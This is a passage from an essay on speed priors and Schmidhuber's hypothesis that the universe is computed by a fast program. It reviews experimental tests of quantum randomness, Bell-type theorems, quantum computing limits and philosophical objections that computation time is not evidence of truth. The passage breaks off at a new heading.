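Schmidhuber predicts that the universe has at most a 2^(-n) chance of lasting 2^n times longer than it has so far. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, so its chance of reaching 14 trillion years would be at most about one in a thousand. This assumes that periods of equal length take about the same amount of computation. He allows an exception if the early states were much harder to compute than later ones, and he admits that the prediction is not verifiable. The prediction also isn't unique to his theory, because an argument associated with the astrophysicist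 Richard Gott gives the same figure without assuming anything about computation. If the present is a random moment in the universe's lifetime, the chance that it falls in the first 2^(-n) of that lifetime is 2^(-n).

Schmidhuber wrote in 2003 that large-scale quantum computation "will not work well", because it would require too many exponentially growing resources. In his lecture for Serious Science, he allows that quantum computers may work well for simulating quantum systems, as may adiabatic ones, which solve a problem by slowly changing a quantum system. But he expects the universal machines that people hope will break codes to fail.

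The 2003 list also includes a prediction that probabilistic algorithms will scale badly if they depend on truly random inputs from the environment. This does not seem to follow. Such algorithms usually run on pseudorandom numbers and work well, so they should also work in a world whose noise comes from a good pseudorandom generator.

### Looking for patterns in decays

Schmidhuber suggested in 2000 that there was no evidence of a hidden rule because nobody had systematically looked for one. Physicists had at least tested radioactive decay for simple regularities. Concas and Lissia (1996), in *Search for non-Poissonian behavior in nuclear β decay*, counted photons from decaying samarium-151 over periods from a thousandth of a second to about 14 hours. They found no departure from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events at a constant average rate. Silverman and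 Strange (2000), in *Experimental tests for randomness of quantum decay examined as a Markov process*, recorded four kinds of nuclear decay and noted whether the count in each interval was odd or even. Whether one count was odd had no effect on whether the next was odd, to within about one part in a thousand.

Other physicists have reported anomalies. The bibliography *Anomalies in Radioactive Decay Rates* (2020) includes reports of changes in the decay rates of cobalt-60 and caesium-137, alongside searches for such effects. In *Search for correlated fluctuations in the β+ decay of Na-22*, Silverman and Strange (2009) describe claims that a "cosmogenic" force correlates separate random processes, and note that these claims were based on inspecting histograms by eye. Even a real change in the average decay rate would not confirm Schmidhuber's prediction, since the individual decays could still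 be random.

*A possible experimental test to decide if quantum mechanical randomness is due to deterministic chaos* proposes a more relevant test. Experimenters would record the intervals between successive decays and plot groups of consecutive intervals as points in space. If the points gather on a fractal shape, the decays follow a chaotic but deterministic rule, as the drips from a tap can. The test might reveal a simple chaotic rule, but it would miss a good pseudorandom generator, which would leave no such shape.

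### Testing for algorithmic randomness

The mathematician Cristian Calude and others have looked for differences between quantum noise and computed noise. *How Random Is Quantum Randomness?* (Calude and Dinneen, 2009) compared strings of 2^32 bits from two quantum sources with the output of mathematical software and the digits of π, and found some statistically significant differences. *Experimental Evidence of Quantum Randomness Incomputability* (Calude, Dinneen and colleagues, 2010) then claimed evidence that no algorithm can exactly reproduce quantum randomness.

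No finite sample of quantum bits can prove that they are uncomputable, because some program prints any given finite string. The evidence has to be indirect, and equipment flaws can produce misleading differences between quantum and pseudorandom bits. For example, a quantum device that generates slightly too many ones will differ from a well-made pseudorandom generator, whether or not its bits are computable.

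*Experimentally Probing the Algorithmic Randomness and Incomputability of Quantum Randomness* (Abbott, Calude and colleagues, 2018) presents tests of randomness based on a method for checking whether a number is prime. The method tries smaller numbers as possible "witnesses" that the number is composite. If it is composite, at least half of the smaller numbers are witnesses, and if it is prime, none are. Random bits normally determine which numbers to try. By a theorem of Chaitin and Schwartz, a long enough string that has no short description is certain to supply a witness for every composite number of a given size. A string produced by a short program has no such guarantee, so it might do worse.

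The study compared a superconducting quantum device with several pseudorandom generators and found no strong advantage for the quantum device. The last test showed significant differences, but they disappeared when the experimenters swapped all the zeros and ones. Swapping them doesn't affect whether a string has a short description, so the differences probably had another cause.

In *Searching for evidence of algorithmic randomness and incomputability* (2021), Kavulich, Van Deren and Schlosshauer repeated these tests with strings 25 times as long. They took 100 strings of about 1.7 billion bits from each generator and used them to expose as composite all 8,220,777 Carmichael numbers up to 10^20, which fool a simpler primality test. They found no significant difference that would point to incomputability. Two of the pseudorandom generators were based on the ciphers AES and Threefish. These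 are short, fast programs with a hidden seed, which is what Schmidhuber expects to find behind quantum noise, so the result fits his hypothesis about as well as it fits true randomness.

One comparison also showed how little the tests can detect. The team's own quantum source had produced only 6.4 million bits, so they cut these into 100 pieces and repeated each piece more than 26,000 times to reach the required length. Two of the four primality-based tests did not detect the repetition, so they have little chance of detecting that bits came from a cipher. Still, the experiment counts somewhat against Schmidhuber's prediction about probabilistic algorithms, because a probabilistic primality test using bits from a physical source worked as expected on millions of numbers.

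*Addendum to: Kolmogorov complexity of sequences of random numbers generated in Bell's experiments* (2018) comes closest to the re-examination of entangled particles that Schmidhuber proposed. It tested 15 series of measurement outcomes from an experiment in Innsbruck. Only seven could be considered statistically random, and only four passed a fuller set of tests. A series from a later experiment with better safeguards passed all the tests. The Innsbruck apparatus no longer exists, so nobody can trace the cause of the failures, although the paper suggests that undetected particles may be responsible. A good pseudorandom generator would have passed the tests, so faulty equipment is a more likely explanation for the failures than the universe's program.

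*Implications of computer science principles for quantum physics* (Bendersky, de la Torre and colleagues, 2014) describes a method that would eventually find any hidden generator. To tell a computer's sequence from one produced by coin tosses, the method runs all programs side by side and stops when some program of L bits has printed the first k × L bits of either sequence. There are at most 2^L programs of L bits, and each has a 2^(-kL) chance of matching the coin tosses by luck. If k is 20, the total chance of a false match is about two in a million.

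This search could take too long to be practical, since finding the 100-bit generator and 256-bit seed in the earlier example would require trying up to about 2^356 programs. Schmidhuber concedes that his prediction is verifiable but not necessarily falsifiable within any time fixed in advance. An unsuccessful search should lower a reasoner's credence only in the generators it would have found, which are the simplest ones.

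### Hidden rules and faster-than-light messages

Experiments on entangled particles also limit what kind of rule could lie behind quantum randomness. In one game, two people far apart each receive a random bit and answer with a bit of their own. They win if their answers match, except when both received a 1, in which case the answers must differ. If they can only prepare their answers in advance, they can win at most 75 per cent of the time. If each measures one of a pair of entangled particles to get an answer, they can win about 85 per cent of the time.

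This is a version of Bell's theorem. If a deterministic rule produces the answers, at least one person's answer must sometimes depend on the bit the other received. Schmidhuber accepts such distant connections. But according to quantum mechanics, nobody can use entangled particles to send a message, so the rule must produce answers that don't let either person work out the other's bit from their own answers alone.

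Bendersky, Senno and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signaling deterministic models for non-local correlations have to be uncomputable*, prove that a computable rule can't keep them hidden forever. They assume that Bob's answer in each round is a computable function of the two input bits and the number of the round, and that Alice and Bob know an upper limit on how fast the computing time grows. Alice can then send Bob a message as follows:

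1. In some rounds, they use input bits that they agreed on in advance. Bob goes through all programs that respect the time limit and picks the first one that fits his answers so far. After finitely many mistakes, he has a program that is always right.
2. In the other rounds, Alice uses a bit of her message as her input. Bob uses his program to find an input of his own for which his answer would depend on hers. His answer then tells him what her bit was.

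The schedule of rounds and inputs must be hard to predict. Otherwise, Bob might settle on a program that works in the practice rounds but fails when Alice sends her message. A computer can generate a suitable schedule if it has somewhat more time than the hidden rule takes, so Alice and Bob don't need true randomness.

Bendersky and colleagues justify the time limit by citing much the same physical bound on computing speed as Schmidhuber does, and that bound need not apply to a computer outside our universe. But a speed prior makes slow rules improbable anyway, so the theorem is more of a problem for Schmidhuber than for someone who thinks only that the world is computable. If messages of this kind are strictly impossible, his fast deterministic rule can't exist.

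He could reply that they are possible but far beyond anyone's ability. The theorem doesn't limit in advance how long Bob will need, and Bob can't tell when he has found the right program. With the 356-bit generator and seed from above, a computer that tried 10^18 programs a second could need about 10^89 seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. So the lack of any such message so far is no evidence against a rule of this kind.

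Schmidhuber could also deny that Alice's and Bob's input bits are independent of the particles, since a single program prints the whole history, including their choices. *An All-Or-Nothing Flavor to the Church-Turing Hypothesis* (2017) proves that for some entangled states, if the measurement choices cannot be described more briefly than by listing them and signalling is impossible, the results must be uncomputable. In Schmidhuber's world, the program is a shorter description of the choices, so the theorem does not apply. Bendersky and colleagues (2014) describe a related "computability loophole". If a computer chooses the measurements, a device could learn to predict its choices and then imitate entangled particles with prepared answers.

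Physicists disagree about how seriously to take this. Pironio (2015) argues in *Random "choices" and the locality loophole* that an experiment whose measurements were chosen by scrambling the latest million tweets with the hashtag #quantum would be at least as convincing as one that used a quantum device to choose them. It is hard to believe that the photons' behavior is correlated with the tweets. One program could generate both, but it would probably need extra instructions to coordinate them, which would lower its weight under any of the priors discussed here.

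Some experiments go further and certify that their output is random. As Kavulich and colleagues explain, results that violate Bell's limit can provide a certificate, but only if the experiment has no loopholes and the experimenters start with some randomness. In 2025, a team from JPMorgan Chase, Quantinuum and other institutions used a different method to certify 71,313 random bits from a 56-qubit quantum computer. They sent it unpredictable problems and required answers faster than a classical computer could plausibly produce them. These methods are reasonable protection against an eavesdropper, but they can't rule out Schmidhuber's hypothesis because they rely on assumptions that contradict it. If he is right, there was no true randomness to start with, and the computer that runs the universe may be far more powerful than any eavesdropper's.

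### How much a quantum computer adds

Quantum computers use qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Describing the joint state of n qubits generally takes 2^n numbers, so a brute-force simulation on a classical computer takes at least about 2^n steps, and nobody knows a fast general method. Schmidhuber bases his prediction on this difficulty. A universe with large quantum computers seems to take much longer to compute than one without them, so it should be much less probable.

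However, the penalty depends on the program's total running time. In 2002 the physicist Seth Lloyd estimated that the observable universe can have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations on about 10^90 bits. A program that takes 10^120 steps to print our history already has a time penalty of about 399 bits. The following figures are only an illustration, and they assume that the program simulates one quantum computer by brute force and otherwise takes 10^120 steps:

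| Qubits | Extra steps | Addition to the 399-bit penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | about 10^16 | about 10^(-104) bits |
| 105 | about 4 × 10^31 | about 6 × 10^(-89) bits |
| 399 | about 10^120 | about 1 bit |
| 1,000 | about 10^301 | about 600 bits |

Up to almost 400 qubits, the quantum computer makes practically no difference. Running the same experiment a million times wouldn't change this, because it would add only 20 bits to the logarithm of the extra steps. The threshold would be lower if the rest of the world took much less computation. At 10^30 steps, for example, a 100-qubit experiment would add about one bit to the logarithm of the total.

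In this range, a speed prior favours quantum computers that work. A program in which they fail beyond a certain size saves almost no time and needs extra instructions to specify when and how they fail. Suppose these instructions take 50 bits. For a 500-qubit machine, however, the program in which it works has a time penalty of 500 bits, while the program in which it fails has a time penalty of 399 bits, plus 50 bits for the extra length. S_Kt therefore favours failure by 2^51 to 1. S_Fast counts the extra length twice, so it favours failure by only about 2 to 1.

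Quantum computing experiments so far fall far below this threshold. In 2019, Google reported that a 53-qubit processor had taken 200 seconds to perform a sampling task that it estimated would take a supercomputer about 10,000 years. Other researchers later found classical methods that needed only hours. In 2024, Google reported a similar task on a 105-qubit processor and estimated that it would take a classical computer 10^25 years. Even if we accept that estimate and assume 10^18 steps a second, the total is about 3 × 10^50 steps, a negligible fraction of 10^120. In 2025, Google reported a 65-qubit calculation that ran about 13,000 times faster than its estimate for a leading supercomputer. The calculation was designed so that another quantum computer could check the result.

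Google's 2024 result on error correction may be the most important one for the prediction that large quantum computers won't work well. The team encoded a single qubit in successively larger groups of physical qubits, and each increase in size roughly halved the error rate. If the world were computed with shortcuts that took effect at this scale, we might have expected the larger groups to do worse. But the result is no evidence against a speed prior with a 399-bit baseline, which gave no reason to expect failure with so few qubits.

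Even code-breaking, Schmidhuber's example of what quantum computers won't be able to do, might not be a problem for the prior. Many codes rely on the difficulty of factoring 2,048-bit numbers. With known methods, a quantum computer would need more than a thousand error-corrected qubits to factor them, so simulating it by brute force would raise the penalty by hundreds of bits or more. But the program that prints our history only has to print the right factors, which the best known classical method could find in roughly 2^112 steps, or about 5 × 10^33. The program would need extra instructions for recognizing when to use this shortcut, but its time penalty would hardly change.

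*The paleoclassical interpretation of quantum theory* (2011) reaches a similar limit from a different starting point. It predicts that quantum computers will provide an exponential speedup only up to a limit that depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the size of the universe and the size of the computer. If that ratio were 10^120, its base-2 logarithm would be about 400, though we don't know how large the universe is. The paper also predicts that ordinary inaccuracy in human devices will stop quantum computers well before they reach this limit. If large quantum computers do fail, such inaccuracy will be the obvious alternative to Schmidhuber's explanation.

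### Classical and quantum clocks

The baseline of 10^120 steps comes from Lloyd's count of quantum operations, which a classical computer can't generally perform one for one. If we treat his 10^90 bits as qubits and simulate them all by brute force, the program takes about 2^(10^90) steps, and its time penalty is about 10^90 bits instead of 399.

No amount of evidence could overcome a penalty of this size. A hypothesis that simply lists the observations needs about one bit of description per bit of data, and humanity will never collect 10^90 bits. A reasoner with a speed prior on a classical machine could still learn to use quantum mechanics for atoms and other small systems, which take little computation to simulate. But she would never believe that it holds exactly for the whole universe, because she would always prefer some approximation that saves computation, even if she had no idea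 where it broke down. Under M, by contrast, the theory's weight depends only on the length of its shortest description.

A defender of speed priors could measure running time on a quantum computer instead. This would reduce the time penalty for Lloyd's universe from about 10^90 bits to about 399, perhaps with a modest addition for overhead, because a classical machine apparently can't simulate a quantum one with only the polynomial slowdown that Filan and colleagues assume. The change would hardly affect M. In an earlier paper, *Universe as quantum computer*, Lloyd finds that a quantum computer starting in an arbitrary state has probability 2^(-l) of starting with a given program of l bits, which is the same weight that M gives the program.

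A quantum reference machine would also remove most of Schmidhuber's predictions. Simulating quantum computers would no longer take so much computation, so there would be no reason to expect them to fail. The prediction about randomness would probably be lost too. If the machine can measure its qubits, it can produce random bits without reading them from the program, so they carry no length penalty. If it can't, its output is a combination of many histories, and the defender needs a rule for weighting them. The standard rule of quantum mechanics gives most of the weight to histories that look random. The prediction about the age of the universe would remain, but Schmidhuber says nobody can verify it.

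Measuring running time on a quantum computer may also be circular. A physicist in 1900 had no reason to choose that measure. If she had measured running time on a classical computer, she would have given exact quantum mechanics a negligible probability before doing any experiments. If she has to know that the world is quantum before she can choose the right kind of computer, the prior can't help her discover it.

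She could avoid this by averaging the two speed priors. The average gives any data at least half the probability that either prior gives them, so her total log loss is at most one bit more than if she had known which clock was right. She can then use her observations to decide between the priors. She needs to have thought of a quantum computer as a possibility, but she doesn't need to know any quantum physics in advance.

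But physics may allow machines faster than quantum computers. To be equally fair to those machines, she would have to include ones that do in one step what takes a quantum computer exponentially many, and then ones that are faster still. A computation would receive a large penalty only if it was slow on every machine to which she gave substantial weight. If she also gave half the weight to M, no program's time penalty could exceed one bit, as in the earlier average of S_Kt and M. To keep the penalty large, she needs a reason to exclude the faster machines, which would have to come from what she already knows about physics.

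## The objection that truth does not depend on cost

The evidence that our world can be computed quickly is weak, so anyone who thinks slow programs are less likely to be true needs another reason. The objection is that no other reason exists, because how long it takes to compute a hypothesis's predictions has nothing to do with whether they are right.

### What the objection claims

A fact is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more likely to hold when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Running times don't meet this condition. Suppose programs C and D have the same length and fit the data equally well, but C needs 2^20 steps to print the data and D needs 2^40. These step counts are mathematical facts, so they hold whichever program describes the world correctly. Working them out gives a reasoner no reason to favour C, so if she had no reason to favour either program before, she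 should still consider them equally likely.

A reasoner may have evidence that a process with limited computing resources produced the world, or that past laws have usually been efficient to compute. The objection is only to penalizing computation time without such evidence.

A speed prior measures running time on a fixed reference machine, so credences don't change when someone buys a faster computer, but they can change when someone learns of a faster algorithm. In 1987 Leslie Greengard and Vladimir Rokhlin published a way of adding up the gravitational forces among n bodies, to any chosen accuracy, in a number of steps roughly proportional to n instead of n^2. For a million stars, that can reduce Levin complexity by up to 20 bits. A reasoner with a speed prior who learned of this method would have had to raise the odds of Newtonian gravity against any rival without such a shortcut by a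 factor of up to a million, and it is hard to believe that anyone did or should have.

### Chemists and their molecules

Scientists often calculate with one theory while believing another. To simulate a protein in water, a chemist typically uses a *force field*, which treats atoms as charged balls and the bonds between them as springs. Most of the computation is adding up the forces between pairs of atoms. The exact quantum treatment describes all the electrons together. Each water molecule has ten electrons and, in one standard version, contributes 24 orbitals that electrons can occupy. The calculation needs a separate number for every way of distributing all the electrons among all the orbitals.

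| Water molecules | Pairs of atoms (force field) | Arrangements of electrons (quantum treatment) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | about 2 × 10^9 |
| 2 | 15 | about 4 × 10^19 |
| 4 | 66 | about 5 × 10^40 |

Doubling the number of molecules multiplies the number of pairs by four or five, but it more than squares the number of arrangements. If a classical computer takes at least one step per arrangement, the time penalty is about 135 bits for four molecules and grows by about 35 bits with each additional molecule.

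The chemist uses the force field because the exact calculation would never finish, but she doesn't believe that molecules contain springs. Many force fields fix the bonds in advance, so a simulated proton can never pass from one water molecule to another. Real protons do this constantly, and running the simulation doesn't make her doubt it. When the force field's results differ from those of a quantum calculation on a small molecule, she concludes that the force field is wrong and adjusts its settings.

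A defender of speed priors can point out that evidence easily outweighs the penalty for a single molecule, which is about 31 bits, but larger collections are a bigger problem. Suppose it takes 350 extra bits of program to say that the quantum law holds for small groups of molecules and that a rule requiring less computation takes over for large ones. At 35 bits per molecule, S_Kt favours the switch once it avoids the exact treatment of more than about ten molecules. Chemists expect no such switch, and they apply the quantum law to a whole glass of water.

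This only shows what chemists believe, and they could be mistaken. Running time would also grow much more slowly with the number of molecules if we measured it on a quantum computer. But chemists extended the law to large collections decades before anyone proposed quantum computers, so they can't have been relying on that measure.

### Counting code instead of worlds

The same issue comes up in the debate about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which many people reject because it implies a vast number of unseen worlds. Aaronson, in *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism*, reports that proponents such as David Deutsch compare it to Copernican astronomy, as an expansion of the universe that follows from Occam's razor, the preference for simple theories. (His title makes clear that he rejects the comparison.)

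Eliezer Yudkowsky defends the many-worlds interpretation on these grounds in *Decoherence is Simple* (2008). He measures a theory's simplicity by the length of the program that generates its predictions. A program for many-worlds contains the laws of quantum mechanics but doesn't list the worlds, so their number doesn't count against it. Similarly, atomic theory isn't complicated just because a gram of hydrogen contains about 6 × 10^23 atoms.

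He then asks why the prior shouldn't also depend on memory or running time. One of his answers is that bits of a program are choices between mutually exclusive possibilities, while steps of computation are not. There are 1,024 ways to add ten bits to a program, and the resulting hypotheses must share the available probability. Running a program for another million steps adds no competing hypotheses. He makes a related point about a thermometer that reads 22 °C. The air in the room has vastly more possible arrangements at 22 °C than at 20 °C, but this doesn't make 22 °C less likely, because the hypothesis doesn't have to specify the actual arrangement.

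This explains why counting alternatives doesn't lead to a time penalty, but it doesn't rule one out. The 50-bit programs must share some probability, and a reasoner could give the fast ones larger shares without breaking any law of probability. Yudkowsky would need a further argument that the shares should be equal.

He also argues that penalizing size has a bad record. People once used Occam's razor to argue that nebulae could not be distant galaxies, because that would mean so many more stars, and the universe has repeatedly turned out to be bigger than people thought. This is a good argument against a penalty proportional to the number of objects, but a much weaker one against a logarithmic penalty. If running time is proportional to the number of galaxies, going from one galaxy to a hundred billion adds only about 37 bits to the penalty, which astronomers' measurements could soon outweigh.

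Another of Yudkowsky's examples shows where the two kinds of prior favour different theories. A spaceship travels so far that, because the universe is expanding, no signal from it can ever reach us again. Yudkowsky argues that we should believe the ship still exists, since a theory on which it vanishes needs an extra law. Suppose that law takes 30 bits. Leaving out one ship saves almost no computation, so a speed prior also favours the theory on which the ship still exists. But the same law would remove everything else too far away for its signals to reach us. If simulating that region took more than about a billion times as long as simulating the rest of the universe, S_Kt would favour the theory with the extra law. No observation would support this conclusion, because the two theories make the same predictions for us.

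Many-worlds is a similar case. Yudkowsky notes that simulating the wave function takes an exponential amount of computation in any version of quantum mechanics, and even more in many-worlds. If measurements collapse the wave function to a single outcome, a program can discard the other branches and save an enormous amount of time. A speed prior on a classical machine would then favour collapse, even if the collapse rule took thousands of bits to state.

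However, M may not favour many-worlds as clearly as Yudkowsky suggests. To predict what one observer will see, a program has to print her observations, not the whole wave function. A many-worlds program therefore needs code to find her in the wave function and bits to specify her branch. A collapse program needs about as many bits for its random outcomes, plus a rule for collapse. Which program is shorter depends on whether it takes more code to state the collapse rule or to locate the observer, and nobody has written both programs in full.

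### Reasons to believe and reasons to use

Philosophers distinguish reasons to believe a theory from reasons to accept it, and this distinction helps describe what goes wrong when computation time influences belief. In *Glymour on Evidence and Explanation*, van Fraassen argues that a feature of a theory gives us more reason to believe it only if it makes the theory more likely to be true. Other virtues, such as telling us more about the world, can be reasons to accept the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* explains that the only belief van Fraassen's acceptance requires is that the theory is empirically adequate, which roughly means that it is right about everything observable. Acceptance also involves a commitment to use the theory's concepts in further research.

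Van Fraassen adds that it may be more rational to pursue a theory that we can test soon. A short computation time is therefore a good reason to pursue a theory. If one theory's predictions take an hour to calculate and another's take a trillion years, a scientist should work on the first, because she can find out whether it is wrong. The longer calculation doesn't make the second theory any less likely to be true.

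Philosophers discuss a related problem under the name "the wrong kind of reason". If a billionaire offers you a million dollars to believe that the number of stars is even, you have a reason to want this belief, and perhaps to take a pill that would produce it, but the offer is not evidence about the number of stars. Similarly, someone who would save a year of computing if a fast hypothesis were true has a reason to hope that it is, but the time saved is not evidence for the hypothesis.

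Some philosophers think that practical benefits can sometimes justify a belief. Even if they are right, this hardly supports the speed prior. The billionaire pays only for the belief itself, whereas a reasoner can save computing time without changing any belief, by running a faster program.

Van Fraassen's argument also counts against the preference for short theories. He imagines a country whose scientists have separate laws for falling bodies, planets, tides, comets and pendulums, all exactly as Newton's theory implies. A scientist there then unifies them in a single theory. The unified theory implies everything the separate laws do and also describes solar systems that nobody has studied, so it can't be more probable than they are.

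Mckay replies in *Explanatory virtues and reasons for belief* that this reasoning would absurdly imply that fitting the data never confirms a theory. He also denies that a theory and its own parts can be competing explanations. This second point matters for universal priors because two programs that predict different data are rivals and neither is part of the other, so van Fraassen's rule about saying more doesn't apply to them. But van Fraassen's demand that a reason for belief make the theory more likely to be true does apply, and it isn't obvious how a program's shortness meets that demand any better than its speed.

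### The parity argument

A defender of speed priors can therefore reply that a program's length, like its running time, is a mathematical fact that stays the same whether the hypothesis is true or false. If this makes running time irrelevant to belief, it should make length irrelevant too. Someone who accepts M already lets length affect the prior, so they need a reason to exclude running time.

One possible reason to give longer programs less weight is that probabilities can't add up to more than one. At most a thousand programs, for example, can each have a probability of a thousandth or more. So for any probability, however small, there is a length beyond which every program has a lower one. This is true of every prior, so it needs no defense. But the constraint is weak. It allows a prior to give some 1,000-bit program more weight than every 10-bit program, and it doesn't require the weight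 to halve with every bit.

The same reasoning applies to running time. At most a million halting programs can have a probability of a millionth or more, and one of those takes the longest, so every slower halting program must have a probability below a millionth. The total probability of all halting programs that run for more than T steps also falls to zero as T grows, because each program has a finite running time and drops out of the total once T reaches it. So even M must eventually give slow halting programs very little weight, although its formula does not include running time.

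### How slowly M discounts slow programs

Under M, this decline is slower than any rate we could calculate. Suppose we could calculate, for each n, a time T after which the halting programs still running have a total weight below 2^(-n). A single n-bit program has a weight of 2^(-n), so any n-bit program still running after T would never halt. We could then solve the halting problem by running each program until T, which is impossible.

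Gregory Chaitin's book *Meta Math! The Quest for Omega* describes Ω, the total weight of all halting programs. As with M(x), running more programs for longer brings us closer to Ω, but we can never tell how close. *Optimal asymptotic bounds on the oracle use in computations from Chaitin's Omega* (2016) cites Chaitin's theorem that any computable system of axioms for arithmetic can prove the values of only finitely many binary digits of Ω. It adds that Robert Solovay constructed a universal machine for which the usual axioms of set theory cannot determine any digits of Ω.

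*Random semicomputable reals revisited* (2011) proves a theorem about numbers like Ω, whose digits are random in the sense that they have no description much shorter than themselves. Getting within 2^(-m) of such a number by adding up a computable series takes at least about as many terms as the longest running time of any halting program of m − c bits, where c is a constant. Under M, the total weight of the programs that run for more than t steps falls below 2^(-1000) only when t is roughly the running time of the slowest halting program of about 1,000 bits. The weight falls much sooner under the speed priors. Under S_Kt, for example, it is below 2^(-1000) by the time t reaches 2^1000.

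Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, count programs instead of adding up their weights. They ask how long we must wait until at most 2^(n-k) of the halting programs of up to n bits are still running. The wait is about BB(k) steps, where BB is again the Busy Beaver function, with a logarithmic correction to k. For example, after we run every program of up to 100 bits for BB(50) steps, about 2^50 (10^15) of those still running will later halt.

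The requirement that probabilities sum to one therefore doesn't explain the 1/t in the speed priors, or any gentler computable rate, even 1/log log T. If a prior gave every halting program at least a fixed fraction of the weight M gives it, the weight on slow programs would fall no faster than it does in M, up to a constant factor. So a prior whose decline obeys any computable limit must reduce the weights of some slow programs by arbitrarily large factors compared with M, which is a substantive penalty that requires a defense.

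### Do most programs stop quickly?

The title of Calude and Stay's *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* suggests such a defence. They show how to calculate a time T such that an N-bit program that hasn't halted by then has a probability below 2^(-k) of ever halting. This doesn't contradict the results above, because the probability has a different meaning here. Calude and Stay choose a program at random and, separately, a time from some computable distribution that they postulate in advance. Any such distribution gives late times very little probability, and we can calculate how little. Their bound comes from this postulate, not from how often programs actually halt late.

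They defend the postulate by showing that the times at which programs can stop are rare. An N-bit program that runs past a limit of about 2^(2N) steps can't stop at an algorithmically random time, one whose binary digits have no much shorter description, because the program and an instruction to count its steps would together be such a description. But there are only 2^N programs of N bits, so they can stop at no more than 2^N different times, which are bound to be rare among all possible times. Their rarity doesn't show that a given program is unlikely to stop at one of them.

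One of their distributions resembles a speed prior. It gives the i-th program in a list 2^(-i) divided by the program's running time, or zero if the program never halts. The sum of these terms is computable, unlike Ω, because slow programs contribute too little to matter, as in speed priors. But this gives no independent reason to think that slow programs are rare.

Calude and Stay consider applying their method to unsolved problems in mathematics. For many conjectures, we can write a program that searches for a counterexample and halts if it finds one. They cite a 3,484-bit program for Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, and a 7,780-bit program for the Riemann hypothesis. They suggest that if such a program runs past the threshold without halting, the conjecture is probably true, but concede that the threshold is far too high for this to be practical.

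We can check this kind of reasoning against a conjecture Franz Mertens made in 1897, that a certain running total over the whole numbers up to n never exceeds the square root of n. Searches up to 10^16 have found no counterexample. Suppose a reasoner allowed a total probability of at most 1/T that the search would end after more than T steps, and knew only that these searches had failed. She would put the chance of a counterexample at no more than about one in 10^16. But Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved in 1985 that a counterexample exists, although nobody has yet found a specific one. The reasoner would have been almost certain of something false because finding a counterexample takes so much computation. This is only one case, though, and many searches really do go on forever.

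### What length has in its favour

Normalization treats length and running time in much the same way, so a defender of M needs another way to distinguish them. The guarantee that M learns every computable source is only of limited help. Sterkenburg points out that a predictor can mix hypotheses with any positive weights that add up to at most one. Its total log loss then exceeds that of any hypothesis in the mixture by at most the base-2 logarithm of one over the hypothesis's weight. For a hypothesis with a weight of 1/1,024, the excess is at most 10 bits, whether its program is short or long, fast or slow.

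Sterkenburg concludes that M predicts well because it dominates its rivals, and that it is unclear what the preference for short programs adds. Other starting distributions yield the same class of priors, so the exact formula isn't essential. If a program's bits are chosen by flipping a coin that lands on zero nine times out of ten, a program of 50 zeros has a weight of about 0.005, while a program of 50 ones has a weight of 10^(-50), although both have the same length.

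A mild time penalty would also be compatible with Sterkenburg's bound. A reasoner could divide each program's weight once by the number of steps it takes before printing its first bit. For a deterministic program that takes 2^40 steps to do so, the penalty would add at most 40 bits to her total loss, however much data arrived later. S_Fast and S_Kt have no such constant limit, because their penalty grows for as long as the program runs. The guarantee therefore counts against these speed priors, but not against every time penalty.

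A better reason for treating length differently from running time is that long programs can fit data by accident. Suppose the data are 100 coin tosses. There are 2^20 programs of 20 bits, so the chance that any of them prints the data is at most 2^(-80). For programs of 90 bits, the limit rises to 2^(-10), and a program long enough to contain the data can always print it. If a 20-bit program prints all 100 bits correctly, luck is a very poor explanation, however long the program ran. Yet S_Kt gives a 20-bit program that takes 2^40 steps the same weight as a 60-bit program that takes one step, even though extra steps don't increase the number of programs that might fit by chance.

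Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a predictor needs extra information about the data to do much better than M. This result also supports the objection. Length limits how much information a hypothesis can contain. A long computation can rearrange the information in a program, but it can't add to it.

These arguments don't show that short programs are more likely to be true. The calculation about coin tosses works for any list of 2^20 hypotheses drawn up in advance, even if each is a thousand bits long. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a function on the numbers 0 to 18 that maps 4, 8 and 11 to themselves. Both x and x^3 − 4x^2 − 6x + 9 fit these observations if we keep only the remainder after dividing by 19, but the second maps 0 to 9 instead of 0. The function x is one of 361 straight lines, and the cubic is one of 361 functions formed by adding a straight line to x^3 −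 4x^2. Since the two families are the same size, counting gives no reason to prefer either.

They also concede, much as Sterkenburg does, that any prior can count as a preference for simplicity in some code. This includes a time penalty, since a suitable code can give slow programs longer codewords. A defender of M must therefore explain why ordinary program length is the right measure. She can at least say that it changes less than running time does when the reference machine changes. Calude and Stay note that a simulator could take an astronomical number of steps to imitate a machine while adding very little to the length of its programs. They ask for an "honest" simulator that neither overcounts nor undercounts time, but they don't define one.

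The parity argument is therefore partly right. Nobody has shown that the world favours short programs, and a defender of M who treats length as evidence of truth is open to the same objection as a defender of speed priors. But if the length penalty is unjustified, that is a reason to trust M less, not to add a second unjustified penalty. And penalizing length does limit accidental fits, which running time doesn't affect.

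Ebtekar and colleagues suggest a different basis for the choice. Following the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, they favour *accessible* methods of prediction, which we could find and use with the information we have. They accept that these may do worse than a method that requires next year's sports results. They speculate that evolution began with a similar bias. In their account, molecules can form simple computing machines, so functions that small circuits can compute would have appeared more often than others. Small circuits are usually fast, so such a bias would probably favour speed as well as simplicity. That might explain why quick hypotheses come to mind first, but it isn't evidence that they are true.

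The formal definition of accessibility depends on information but not computation time, which makes sense for a reasoner with unlimited computing power. A reasoner with limited computing power can no more use a method that takes 2^100 steps than one that needs next year's results. Such a reasoner has to decide what to do about hypotheses that it can describe in a few lines but can never run.

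## The reasoner's own costs, in belief or in decision

Every program that a reasoner with limited computing power runs takes time and electricity and displaces other work. She can account for this by lowering her credence in slow programs, as a speed prior does. Or she can leave her credences alone and consider these demands when she decides which programs to run and which bets to make. The two methods often lead to the same actions, so telling them apart takes some care.

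### A timetable for trying programs

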